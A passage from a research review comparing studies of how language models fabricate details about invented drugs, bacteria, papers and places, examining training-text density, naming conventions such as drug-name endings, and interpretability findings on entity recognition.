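The evidence on fake papers that the user names comes mainly from the two medical studies that include them among other traps, and neither isolates them. Lu and colleagues group papers with guidelines and medical authorities. That group also includes the question about the invented tumour index "CRHI", so it is broader than its name suggests.

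Allaf and Ozcan report that none of the 40 responses to invented items in their section on cases and landmark studies was "clinically consequential", compared with 28 of 40 in the section on skull measurements and the mechanics of moving teeth. The gap comes largely from the scoring rules, which class an invented treatment protocol as a clinical matter and an invented citation or person as only an obstacle to checking. A model could describe every fake paper in detail and still score zero, so the result doesn't show that models are careful about papers and people.

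Across all 45 invented items, 22% of responses expressed some uncertainty, from 9% for Llama 3.3 70B to 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the researchers detected uncertainty by searching for 36 patterns of wording, which measures how a response is phrased rather than whether it treats the invented thing as real. The rate also pools all 26 types, so it doesn't show differences between them.

For papers, these studies therefore support only the weak claim that 2025 models often fail when a medical conversation relies on a source that does not exist. They give no rate for invented papers alone, or for invented people, that is comparable to the HalluLens rates for medicines or bacteria.

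### Why the studies cannot be combined into one ranking

It is tempting to put all these results in order anyway. A second test of invented bacteria shows what would go wrong. Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, made up 200 names by four recipes, with 50 names each. The recipes are:

- two English words, as in "Blue Apple"
- two Latin words, as in "Corpus magnum"
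- a real genus with an invented species name, as in "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real species name, as in "Pseudobacterium coli"

They gave these names to 57 models and asked them to rate their knowledge of each bacterium as limited, intermediate or extensive, but not to describe it. Two of the three versions of the question also let the models answer that they had no information. The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge on less than 1% of prompts, and the worst on about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a failure, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%. In the version without a "no information" option, this stricter count treats even the most cautious available answer as a failure.

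Six models failed between 50% and 82% of the time on the invented medical details of Omar and colleagues. Comparing these rates with the ones above suggests that models invent far more about illnesses than about bacteria. HalluLens suggests the opposite, with the most invention about bacteria and the least about medicines (it has no category for diseases), so something other than subject matter must explain at least one of the two results.

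Several differences between the bacteria and medical tests could explain their different results. Münch and colleagues ask a model directly how much it knows, which invites it to check, while the medical test includes the invented detail in a patient's notes without drawing attention to it. A model that would write a paragraph on *Escherichia phantasmus* can pass the bacteria test by choosing "limited", but the medical test counts elaborating on serum neurostatin as a failure. A quarter of the bacteria have names like "Blue Apple", which hardly anybody would take for a species. The bacteria range covers 57 models, while the medical one covers only six.

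Comparing one model across studies removes only the last of these differences. GPT-4o treated 22% of invented medicines as real in HalluLens and elaborated on 53% of the invented details in the patient descriptions. The rates may differ because models treat medicines differently from tests and diseases, or because they accept an invented detail more readily in a patient's history than in a bare question. The published rates fit both explanations equally well.

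Older tests that cover many topics with one method don't avoid the problem. *HypoTermQA* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 hallucinated for 44% of hypothetical terms and 5% of real ones, while Llama 2 70B did so for 41% and 9%. This is good evidence that models hallucinate much more about terms that don't exist. But the paper's results table doesn't break the results down by subject, only by whether the terms exist, how the researchers found the real ones and which check a response failed. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023), which introduced the UnknownBench test set, reached a similarly general conclusion, that models frequently fail to express uncertainty about things beyond their knowledge.

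Two of the medical studies happen to use the same invented word. Omar and colleagues use "serum neurostatin" as the name of a laboratory test, while Lu and colleagues give "Neurostatin" as an example of an invented drug. The two studies used different kinds of prompt and scored responses by different rules, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of category. Asking one model about both the test and the drug, with the same wording and judge, would change the category while keeping the name nearly constant.

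## Does the amount of training text about a category explain its rate?

The most natural explanation for the gaps between categories is that the training text covers some categories more than others. Because invented entities of every kind are absent from that text, its coverage can matter only indirectly, through the amount of text about the category (medicines in general) or about parts of the name (*lusitanica*, which occurs in the names of many real species).

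One of two rival predictions is that fabrication falls steadily as the amount of training text about a category rises. A model trained on a lot of text about national capitals has seen every real one many times, so a fake should stand out. A model trained on little text about soil bacteria can't tell a fake name from a real one, because most of the real names are just as new to it.

Alternatively, fabrication might be most common for categories with a moderate amount of training text. With almost no relevant text, a model finds nothing familiar in the question and responds that it doesn't know. With a lot, it can detect that the thing isn't real. With a moderate amount, it can write a convincing description but can't detect the fake.

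Both predictions give low rates for well-covered categories and differ only for sparsely covered ones, so comparing moderately and heavily covered categories can't distinguish between the two predictions.

### How a familiar name could suppress "I don't know"

A peak in the middle would require a mechanism that makes a model answer when it is partly familiar with a subject, and research on models' internal workings has found a possible one.

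In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two small versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of many components, only a few of them active at once. For each component they calculated

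separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

and the reverse difference for components that respond to unknown entities. A component active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones, for example, would score 0.85. To find signals that work for every kind of entity, they took each component's lowest score across the four types and chose the component whose lowest score was highest.

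The winning components respond to players, films, songs and cities. The "unknown" component is active on Wilson Brown, a made-up player. It is also active on "Michael Joordan", which differs from a real player's name by one letter, and "Turquoise Submarine", which differs from a real Beatles title by one word.

Ferrando and colleagues also changed the strength of these components while asking the chat version of the smallest model 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model refused some of them. Strengthening the "unknown" component made it refuse almost all of them for every type, and it even refused to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that component's direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously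 declined to describe. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, report a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, but internal features that respond to known entities suppress that default. A question about Michael Jordan activates those features and the model answers, while a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up name, doesn't activate them and the model declines. The paper also gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a real AI researcher whose name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question.

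This kind of failure would make the rate highest for categories with a moderate amount of training text, because a model can recognise a name without knowing facts about its owner. The same could happen when an invented name contains familiar parts.

The evidence that this explains differences between categories is much weaker. Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues compared categories such as medicines and bacteria, and most of the unknown entities that Ferrando's team used are real but obscure. Lindsey's team got satisfying insight from their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their cases as proofs that a mechanism exists in certain contexts.

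Gemma 2 9B also poses a problem for the theory. Ferrando and colleagues found the familiarity signals in this model, but in HalluLens it treated 70% of invented animals and 88% of invented bacteria as real. Nobody seems to have checked whether recombined Latin names fail to trigger the "unknown" signal or trigger it without stopping the model from describing the species.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, they trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to flag invented names, dates and citations in the models' own long answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, a classifier gave an invented item a higher score than a genuine one about 87% of the time. A model's internal state can therefore carry a good deal of information about which details are invented, even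 when the model states them as fact.

### Invented businesses in obscure and famous places

HalluLens directly tests the effect of density while keeping the category fixed. Bang and colleagues sorted the cities and countries in their business and event questions into three groups by how often the place names occur in Google's collection of digitised books. They compared how often models accepted invented businesses and events in places of low, middle and high frequency. The main difference between the groups is therefore how much the model is likely to have read about the location.

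Bang and colleagues write in the main text that the mean rate was lowest for places of middle frequency, but in the appendix that it was highest. "Lowest" is almost certainly a slip, because in both places they explain why models refuse less and hallucinate more in the middle group. Bang and colleagues suggest that models recognise that they know little about obscure places and know famous places well enough to spot a fake, but are least sure of their own knowledge in between.

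The results fit a peak better than a steady fall, but they are weak evidence. The written account gives neither the three rates nor a test of whether the differences exceed chance. If the 1,800 business and event names divide evenly, each group has about 600. For a single model with a fabrication rate near 20%, chance alone could then move a group's rate by about three percentage points.

The frequency of a place name in books is also only a rough measure of how much training text there is about the place's restaurants. The result may not extend from places to categories either, because the test compares how much a model has learned about individual places such as Bhutan, while bacteria and medicines are two whole fields of knowledge.

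The idea of a peak could also fit any ranking of categories if someone infers the amount of training text from the fabrication rates. Low rates for medicines could mean that models have read a lot about them, high rates for bacteria that they have read a middling amount, and low rates for a third category that they have read almost nothing. A test would have to establish how much text each category has before looking at the rates.

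### Rare names and a count of the text

PHANTOMBENCH comes closer to this, because Jung and Gonen counted how often names occur in Dolma, an open collection of training text with more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used only invented names that had no matches. For comparison, they collected real names that were rare (at most 15 matches) or common (at least 500).

They then correlated abstention on invented names with abstention on real ones, both rare and common. The 64 data points are the combinations of eight models, four question types (existence, meaning, date and place) and two kinds of name (terms and entities). The correlation was 0.755 for rare names and 0.322 for common names. Squaring the correlations shows that abstention on rare names accounts for about 57% of the variation in abstention on invented names, and abstention on common names for about 10%.

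Jung and Gonen distinguish five kinds of abstention, and most models also used these in similar proportions for rare and invented names. With common names, these models more often declined to give the requested fact while assuming that the thing existed.

This supports part of the density explanation. Models seem to respond to a name with no training text much as they do to a name with very little, so invented names fall at the bottom of the same scale of training text as real ones.

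But Jung and Gonen calculated the correlation across models and question types, with all the categories of entity pooled. If invented elections and invented festivals swapped rates in every model, the pooled rates and the 0.755 correlation would stay the same. Much of the correlation probably arises because models that are cautious about rare names are also cautious about invented ones. The comparison also leaves out names with between 16 and 499 matches, so it would miss a peak in that range, where one might well be.

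Jung and Gonen's samples allow a crude comparison of categories. They found no rare legal terms, since every real legal term in their source had more than 15 matches. If fabrication fell steadily as the density of training text rose, the rate for invented legal terms should have been relatively low. But when asked what these terms meant, models invented an answer 41% of the time on average, the third-highest rate of the 17 categories.

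Elections had the lowest rate of invention of the 12 categories, despite having the fewest entries in the sample of common names. That sample has between 94 and 100 entries for nine categories, but only 74 for competitions, 55 for social issues and 23 for elections, presumably because few other names in these three reached 500 matches. If invention fell steadily as training text increased, these three would have higher rates than the rest, but they averaged 29%, against 33% for the other nine.

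Neither comparison is strong. Dolma contains an enormous amount of writing about elections, but the same election appears under many different names, so counting exact names understates how much there is. Legal terms may have many matches partly because some of them are also ordinary words. Ranking categories by the amount of text about them could therefore give a quite different order from ranking them by how often their members' names occur. Still, neither case supports a steady fall.

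### Does density predict errors about real things?

Much of the intuition behind the density explanation comes from tests on real things, in which models often make more errors about rarer ones. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, collected about 7,900 names of real things from users' conversations with chatbots and asked 15 models to describe each one. They checked the descriptions claim by claim against web pages. The table gives the percentage of claims that the pages supported, for four of the models and on average. It excludes descriptions in which the model abstained.

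| Model | People | Finance | Culture | Places | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 | 92 | 94 | 93 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 91 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 82 | 76 | 85 | 86 |
| Average of 15 models | 79 | 87 | 88 | 90 | 90 |

On average, models scored lowest on people, 11 points below places and computing. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception, with its best score on people, but it described only 73% of the things it was asked about, the lowest share of any model. Among models without web search, the share of error-free descriptions fell as names became rarer. Zhao and colleagues estimated rarity by how improbable each name was under Llama 3 8B. In another comparison, all eight models also did worse on things without a Wikipedia page.

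Rarity predicts errors about real things, at least in models of that generation. It is less clear whether rarity also explains why models make more errors in some domains than in others, because Zhao and colleagues don't compare equally rare names across domains. Models may have done badly on people because users asked about people more obscure than the names in other domains, or because biographies are full of dates and places that are easy to get wrong.

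The effect of rarity also varies by model. In another part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues asked models about real Wikipedia topics, sorted into ten difficulty levels by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet got a larger share of their attempted questions wrong when the topic was obscure. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate stayed roughly constant, probably in part because it declined more than half of all the questions.

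Rarity had almost no effect on much newer models when they had to supply medical codes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge notes and asked for the matching codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of numbered medical concepts. When the models had no search tool, between 11% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current American edition. Some of these were outdated or belonged to another country's edition, but others were invented.

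Born and colleagues then estimated how common each medical concept is by running commercial software over 100,000 discharge notes. They compared this with how often the models gave a nonexistent code for the concept when the relevant phrase was already marked in the text. The correlation was −0.0386. The models invented codes slightly more often for rarer concepts, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance, but frequency accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself, including misspellings and one-off abbreviations, made no detectable difference.

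This is good evidence that a diagnosis being common does little to stop models from inventing a code for it, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of training text in general. The concepts here are real and the models invent the codes, whereas the prompts in HalluLens ask about things that are themselves invented. Doctors may also write about a concept constantly while almost nobody writes out its code in full, so training text for the codes could be sparse for common and rare diagnoses alike. Frequency was measured in hospital notes rather than training text. The correlation also detects only straight-line relationships, so it could be close to zero even if invention peaked at middling frequency.

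### The bound from facts that appear once

There is also a mathematical argument that density should matter for real facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by Kalai and colleagues, builds it on the singleton rate, which is the share of training statements of some kind that give a fact found nowhere else in the training text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model fresh from pretraining must make errors at a rate of at least roughly

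err ≥ singleton rate − small corrections

where the corrections shrink as the training text grows and as the number of possible wrong answers rises. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 20 / 100, or 20%, so the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Text about national capitals repeats nearly every fact many times, so the singleton rate there is close to zero and the bound allows almost perfect answers.

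The reasoning relies on an old idea in statistics that if a fifth of the items in a large sample appear only once, the chance that the next item will be new is also about a fifth. *Innovation* (2026) describes a related result from Kalai and Santosh Vempala. If a model's probabilities match those of its training text, its hallucination rate roughly equals the total probability of the true statements that the text leaves out. Their original paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests that a bound of this kind can help explain why models hallucinate some types of fact more than others.

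The theorem averages errors over questions drawn in the same proportions as the training text. That text contains nothing about the invented bee *Penapis lusitanica*, so a question about it has no weight in the average. Two models with the same error rate in the theorem's sense could differ completely on invented bees, one describing all of them and the other none. The theorem therefore doesn't predict high rates for invented entities in categories full of one-off facts, such as obscure species.

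The bound also applies most directly to models that have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to abstain far more often than the writers of its training text did. The model's probabilities then stop matching those of the text, and the lower limit on errors no longer applies. Even where the bound holds, the actual error rate can be much higher.

Using the bound to make predictions about invented entities requires assuming that a model treats an invented name like a real name it has never seen in training. The PHANTOMBENCH correlation gives that assumption some support. The bound would then suggest that models invent details steadily less often as density rises, but the place test and the figures for legal terms and elections don't show this pattern.

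### What happens when a model gets more text about a field?

All this evidence compares things that already differ in how much training text they have. A more informative test would give one model more text about a single category and see whether its fabrication rate changes. Jung and Gonen come close to this by comparing specialised models with general ones. The rates below are for invented medical or legal terms, averaged over the four question types.

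| Field | General model | Fabrication rate (%) | Specialised model | Fabrication rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90 | MedGemma 4B | 47 |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 67 | BioMistral 7B | 76 |
| Law | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 64 | SaulLM 7B | 90 |

Training on more text about a field did not consistently help the three specialised models spot fakes. MedGemma invented details 43 points less often than its general counterpart, but BioMistral did so 9 points more often and SaulLM 26 points more often.

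The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training text, because the specialised models may also differ in the later training that teaches a model when to decline. MedGemma might have improved because it learned more medicine, or because its developers trained it to be more careful about medical questions. SaulLM might have got worse because legal text gave it more material for made-up answers, or because specialisation weakened the general model's tendency to decline. Jung and Gonen don't report how often the specialised models decline questions about real terms, which would help to show whether a model knows more or just refuses more often. Three pairs of small models are also too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that more training text about a field can go with much more invention about it.

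## Do names that follow a category's naming rules draw more invention?

A model trained on a lot of text about a field learns what names in that field look like and which descriptions usually follow them. If this leads it to treat made-up names of the same form as real, it should invent details more often in categories with strict naming rules and, within a category, for names that follow those rules.

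### How much a name reveals

Generic medicine names probably follow the strictest rules. The World Health Organization (WHO) selects international names for pharmaceutical substances, and the names of related substances share a common part. According to WHO's *Health products policy and standards*, this lets doctors and pharmacists recognise from the name that a substance belongs to a group with similar effects. WHO's *INN Stem Book 2018* (2017), the official list of these parts, is 220 pages long. Many of the parts are endings, such as "-adol" for painkillers, "-antel" for drugs against parasitic worms, and "-aldrate" for antacids made from aluminium salts, all from the online list *International Nonproprietary Names (INNs)*.

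The first word of a Latin species name is the genus, a group of closely related species, and the second distinguishes one species within it, often by describing its appearance or where it lives. Anyone who knows the genus can tell roughly what kind of organism the name belongs to, but no single ending marks all bees or all grasses.

Event names that begin with "Battle of" or "Conference on" include the kind of event and a place or topic. "Polish Amarante municipal election", one of Jung and Gonen's invented names, includes the kind of event, a nationality and a place, but no clue to who won. The ending of a drug's name is more useful for guessing because it indicates what the drug treats, which is the most obvious thing to ask about a drug.

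Festivals and elections both have formulaic names, but in PHANTOMBENCH festivals drew the most invention of the 12 entity categories and elections the least. Formulaic names alone therefore can't be enough to make models invent more.

### Dimicillin and dimiglimto

Mo and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing names within one category, medicines. They started from an American Medical Association list of 655 drug-name parts, mostly endings, each with an example drug and a definition of its class. They dropped two drugs with irregular names, leaving 653. For each, they used the real drug name (such as ampicillin), a fake name with the same ending (dimicillin) and a nonsense word that shares only the beginning of the fake name (dimiglimto).

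The nonsense stems are pronounceable, are as long as the stems they replace, and appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The researchers also searched Google for every fake name to check that no medicine already had it.

They gave the names to ten models, ranging from a medical model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in two tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the question is "What is dimicillin?" and the options are the definition that matches the ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open-ended task, the question is whether dimicillin is effective and appropriate for treating a condition that the matching real drug treats. A judge model labels whether the response treats the drug as real.

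Across both tasks, models were more cautious about the nonsense words than about the fake drugs, so the ending must have caused the difference.

For three of the models, Mo and colleagues also report responses to real and fake names by type of drug. Combining the types gives these overall rates, in per cent. The multiple-choice columns show how often the model picked the definition that matches the name's ending, and the open-question columns show how often it treated the drug as real.

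| Model | Multiple choice, real names | Multiple choice, fake names | Open question, real names | Open question, fake names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 43 | 23 | 55 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54 | 25 | 74 | 36 |
| Meditron3 7B | 63 | 33 | 86 | 71 |

The multiple-choice rates for fake names look low, but they leave out cases where the model accepted the name by picking the definition of an unrelated drug. A model guessing blindly among the four options would reach 25%, but these models didn't have to guess, because one option was to say that the drug doesn't exist.

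On the open question, small models are poor at separating real drugs from fake ones. OLMo 3 treated 55% of real drugs and 39% of fake ones as real, a selectivity of only 16 percentage points. The true rates may be slightly higher, because the judge found about 11% fewer acceptances than human annotators did in a sample of 300 responses.

Models still accepted many fake drugs when the prompt was just "What is dimicillin?", with no medical condition and no options to choose from. They also accepted some names made from everyday words unrelated to medicine, such as "tablecillin". Asking models to reason before answering made them accept fewer fake drugs, but they also rejected slightly more real ones.

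Larger models did not do better on the multiple-choice task. Llama 3.1 70B and the two Gemini models matched fake names to the drug class that uses their ending more often than the 7-billion-parameter models did. Larger models may have learned the endings better, in which case learning more pharmacology can make a model more likely to treat a fake name as real.

### Does a model know the drug or only its ending?

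The same idea can show how a model arrives at a correct answer about a real drug. A model that calls ampicillin an antibiotic may know about ampicillin, or it may only know about "-cillin". To separate the two, Mo and colleagues compared the probability p that a model gives to the matching answer for four versions of each name:

- RR, the real name
- NR, a nonsense stem with the real ending
- RN, the real stem with a nonsense ending
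- NN, nonsense for both

(WHO uses "stem" for the part that related drugs share, but Mo and colleagues use it for the part that is particular to one drug.) In the open question, p is the probability of "Yes" as opposed to "No". The total signal is p_RR − p_NN, which measures how much more strongly the model responds to the real name than to pure nonsense. Three scores divide up this total:

ending score = (p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

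stem score = (p_RN − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

whole-name score = (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

The whole-name score measures what the model gains only when the right stem and the right ending occur together. The three scores always add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 with only the ending kept, 0.3 with only the stem kept, and 0.2 with neither. The total signal is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. The ending score is (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 0.71, so most of the model's apparent knowledge of this drug would come from the name's ending. The stem score is (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 0.14, and the whole-name score is (0.9 − 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.2) / 0.7, also 0.14.

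Mo and colleagues averaged each score over ten sets of nonsense replacements. They classed a drug as having no signal if its total signal was not reliably above 0.1. Otherwise they classed it by its highest score, if that score was at least 0.1 above the next highest. The table shows the percentage of the 653 real drugs in each of the three main classes. The remaining drugs depended on the stem or had mixed scores.

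| Model and task | Ending | Whole name | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, multiple choice | 18 | 18 | 59 |
| OLMo 3 7B, open question | 12 | 26 | 51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 32 | 24 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, open question | 17 | 29 | 40 |
| Meditron3 7B, multiple choice | 31 | 23 | 37 |
| Meditron3 7B, open question | 6 | 15 | 73 |

A model can have no signal for different reasons. OLMo 3 often responds to a real drug as it would to nonsense because it recognises neither. Meditron3 has no signal for 73% of drugs in the open question because it treats almost any string of letters as a drug.

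*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, adds that the rarer a drug was in the training text, the more the model's answers depended on the drug's ending. The paper supports this only for the multiple-choice task, where the correlation between a drug's frequency and its ending score was −0.21. In the open question it was −0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. Still, the weak pattern suggests that a model may fall back on the ending when it has read too little about the drug itself.

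### How many endings work?

To see whether an ending has the same effect on any stem, Mo and colleagues attached each ending to ten nonsense stems and tested OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5 on the resulting names. The paper is inconsistent about the results. The main text says that few endings have a consistent effect, but an appendix describes stable effects as widespread in OLMo 3, with similar trends in Qwen 2.5.

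Another appendix gives numbers that fit the main text better. The researchers classified the fake names using the same method as for the real drugs, which shows how many drew a reliably stronger response than pure nonsense. In the multiple-choice task, 23% did so for OLMo 3, 33% for Qwen 2.5 and 31% for Meditron3. In the open question, none of the 653 names did so for any of the three models. An ending can therefore raise the average acceptance rate even though its effect on a given name depends heavily on the stem.

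The most reliable endings mainly belong to inhibitors, drugs that block a particular protein, such as PARP, EGFR, KRAS or MEK, which are all targets of cancer drugs. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the consistent meaning of these endings. If they are right, a naming pattern's effect depends on how precisely it predicts the answer, so a pattern that only marks something as a medicine would have less effect.

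### Where the invented facts come from

When a model treats a fake drug as real, it often describes it using facts about real drugs. Mo and colleagues checked each claim in 70 such responses against information on real medicines. They found facts about real drugs in 55 responses (79%), often because the model presented the fake drug as another name for a real one. In 22 of those 55, every claim could be traced to a real drug, while the other 33 also included fabricated claims. The remaining 15 responses contained no traceable claims.

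The same borrowing affects real drugs with high ending scores. A score above 1 means the ending attached to a nonsense stem drew a stronger response than the real name did. OLMo 3 described antazoline, an antihistamine with a score of 2.27, as a drug that narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. When asked about seliciclib, a little-known cancer drug, it listed trials and targets that belong to other drugs ending in "-ciclib".

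These responses rarely show the user that the model relied on the ending. The researchers took 70 drugs that each model had identified mainly by their endings and asked the three small models to answer the multiple-choice question and explain their choice. With real names, the models picked the matching definition 172 times but mentioned the ending in only seven explanations. With fake names, they picked it 109 times and mentioned the ending 22 times. Twelve of those 22 mentions came from OLMo 3, which picked the matching definition 26 times, so it mentioned the ending in nearly half of its matching answers when it had no other clue.

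Responses that accepted a fake drug seldom contained hedges either. On the open question, 34% of Meditron3's acceptances and 27% of OLMo 3's expressed some uncertainty. Only 2% did for Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable of the three models, so users who relied on tone would get the least warning from it.

### Tracing the ending inside a model

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to find where in a model the ending has its effect. They ran a prompt with a fake drug such as dimicillin and saved the model's internal states. They then ran the same prompt with the matching nonsense word, but replaced the internal state at a single layer and position in the text with the saved one. If the model became more likely to give the matching answer, that state must carry information from the ending.

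They did this for 168 sets of names covering 56 endings, in OLMo 3 and Qwen 2.5. Restoring the real ending had large effects at the last piece of the drug's name, in roughly the second to tenth layers, and at the end of the prompt, in later layers. Restoring the real stem instead had much weaker effects. The models seem to combine the ending with the rest of the name early on, then pass the result to the point where they produce their answer.

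The researchers also trained a method to find one direction in OLMo 3's internal state that separates accepting a name's ending from calling the drug non-existent. They tested it on 150 fake names not used to find it. At the strongest setting, pushing the model one way along this direction changed 84% of its confident matches to "non-existent drug". Pushing it the other way changed 76% of its confident rejections to the matching definition. A random direction had almost no effect.

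These experiments show that the ending causes the answer in these two models, at least for names where it has a clear effect. The researchers kept only sets in which the real name scored more than 0.1 above the nonsense word, which excluded many of the drugs. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently. The direction resembles the signals for known and unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, but nobody seems to have tested whether the two are related.

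### Accepting names without a real ending

Two medical models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT-o1, often treated even nonsense words as medicines. Meditron3 is Qwen 2.5 7B with further training on medical text, so comparing it with the original shows what that training changed. In the open question, acceptance of fake drugs rose from 36% to 71%, and acceptance of real drugs rose from 74% to 86%. HuatuoGPT-o1 was also among the most accepting models. Medical training seems to have made these models less sceptical about any name in a medical question. That would fit Jung and Gonen's result for BioMistral, which invented details more often than the general model it was compared with.

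Mo and colleagues report that language models have mistaken the names of Pokémon, the fictional creatures of a Nintendo game franchise, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists. They cite *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether models can recognise fabricated medications, but they do not say how often the mistake occurred.

Pokémon names are not based on WHO's rules. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026), which used the same method to disguise drug slang in tweets, notes that Pokémon names often blend or slightly alter existing words. Such names can sound like brands of medicine, but their place in a list of medicines probably matters more. Naming rules can make an invented drug more convincing, but a model may accept a name that follows none of them if the context presents it as a drug.

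### Do Latin names explain the high rates for plants and bacteria?

Latin names might work as drug endings do, which would help explain why HalluLens found the most invention about bacteria and plants. Recombined species names contain even more real material than dimicillin does, because both words come from real species. A model that knows the genus could infer the kind of organism and describe a typical member. The response that called the invented *Psychomyiella retortus* a caddisfly fits this account.

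This inference remains untested. Mo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to other biomedical naming systems. The nearest evidence from another naming system is also about medicines. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow? (2025)* reports that models rely too much on names when identifying the ingredients of Chinese drugs. Those drugs are real, so the result is only weak evidence on whether names make models accept things that don't exist.

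Latin names also may not explain much of the difference between categories. Animals, plants and bacteria all have two-part Latin names, so the naming rule can't by itself explain the 24-point gap between animals and bacteria in HalluLens. The names could still explain it if, for example, those of bacteria revealed more than those of animals, but HalluLens did not measure that.

The method used for drugs would work for species with few changes. Researchers could combine a real or nonsense genus with a real or nonsense second word, ask the same question about all four versions and compare how often models invent details. Münch and colleagues did part of this by making up bacteria names in four ways, but they didn't ask models to describe the bacteria.

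### Why medicines still have low rates

Medicine names have the most informative endings of any category here, but in HalluLens, medicines had the lowest average invention rate of the four categories with recombined names. If regular naming were the main reason invention rates differ between categories, medicines should be near the top.

The two results can both be true because Mo and colleagues compare names within medicine, while HalluLens compares medicine with other fields. Suppose a model accepts 10% of invented drugs with meaningless names, 30% of those with endings used in real drug names, and 80% of invented plants. The real endings triple the rate for drugs, but it remains far below the rate for plants. Something else would have to keep the rate low for all medicines, possibly caution that developers trained into their models for medical questions.

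The HalluLens names may also lack the endings that WHO's naming system uses to mark a drug's class. Trixide-H Tablet, one of its invented medicines, looks like a brand name with a dosage form attached. WHO's system covers only generic names, and companies choose brand names themselves. If most of the invented medicines in HalluLens look like this one, its low rate applies to unfamiliar brands and may not hold for 2,000 names like dimicillin. Running both kinds of name through the same templates would show whether models respond to them differently.

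## Does the fact asked for matter as much as the category?

A probe names a thing and asks for a fact about it, and some facts are much easier to make up than others. A landmark's country is easy because there are only about 200 to choose from, and "the United States" is a fair guess for a hall with an English name. An unknown person's father is harder because he is usually unknown too, so a model that answers has to invent a second person. If models invent more when the answer is easy to make up, a category could have a high rate because of the facts researchers ask for, rather than the kind of thing it is.

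### Four questions about the same names

PHANTOMBENCH allows a check, because Jung and Gonen put the same four kinds of question (existence, date, place and meaning) to all 17 categories. Averaging their published rates over the six models that answered the full set gives these fabrication rates, in per cent, for seven of the categories and for all 17:

| Category | Existence | Date | Place | Meaning |
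|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 22 | 21 | 28 | 47 |
| Festivals | 19 | 28 | 40 | 42 |
| Legal terms | 21 | 23 | 30 | 41 |
| Historical events | 17 | 28 | 34 | 33 |
| Creative works and places | 18 | 24 | 35 | 29 |
| Shows and exhibitions | 14 | 22 | 30 | 28 |
| Elections | 9 | 14 | 22 | 25 |
| All 17 categories | 16 | 22 | 29 | 33 |

On average, the models treated an invented thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists and 33.4% of the time when asked what it means. Part of that gap is probably because the meaning question presupposes that the thing exists. Presupposition can't be the only factor, though, since the date, place and meaning questions all presuppose existence and their averages still differ by up to 11 percentage points.

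The ranking of categories also depends on the question. Diseases have the highest rate of invented details among the 17 when the question is about meaning, but rank 11th for both dates and places. Elections rank at or near the bottom for every question.

We can separate the effects of question and category with the method used earlier for model and category. Across the 68 averages (17 categories, four questions), the question accounts for about 67% of the variation and the category for 21%. Without the existence question, the only one that doesn't assume the thing exists, the shares are 49% and 34%. So for these categories, the fact asked for matters at least as much as the category. The result might differ for a set that included Latin species names, which had some of the highest rates in HalluLens.

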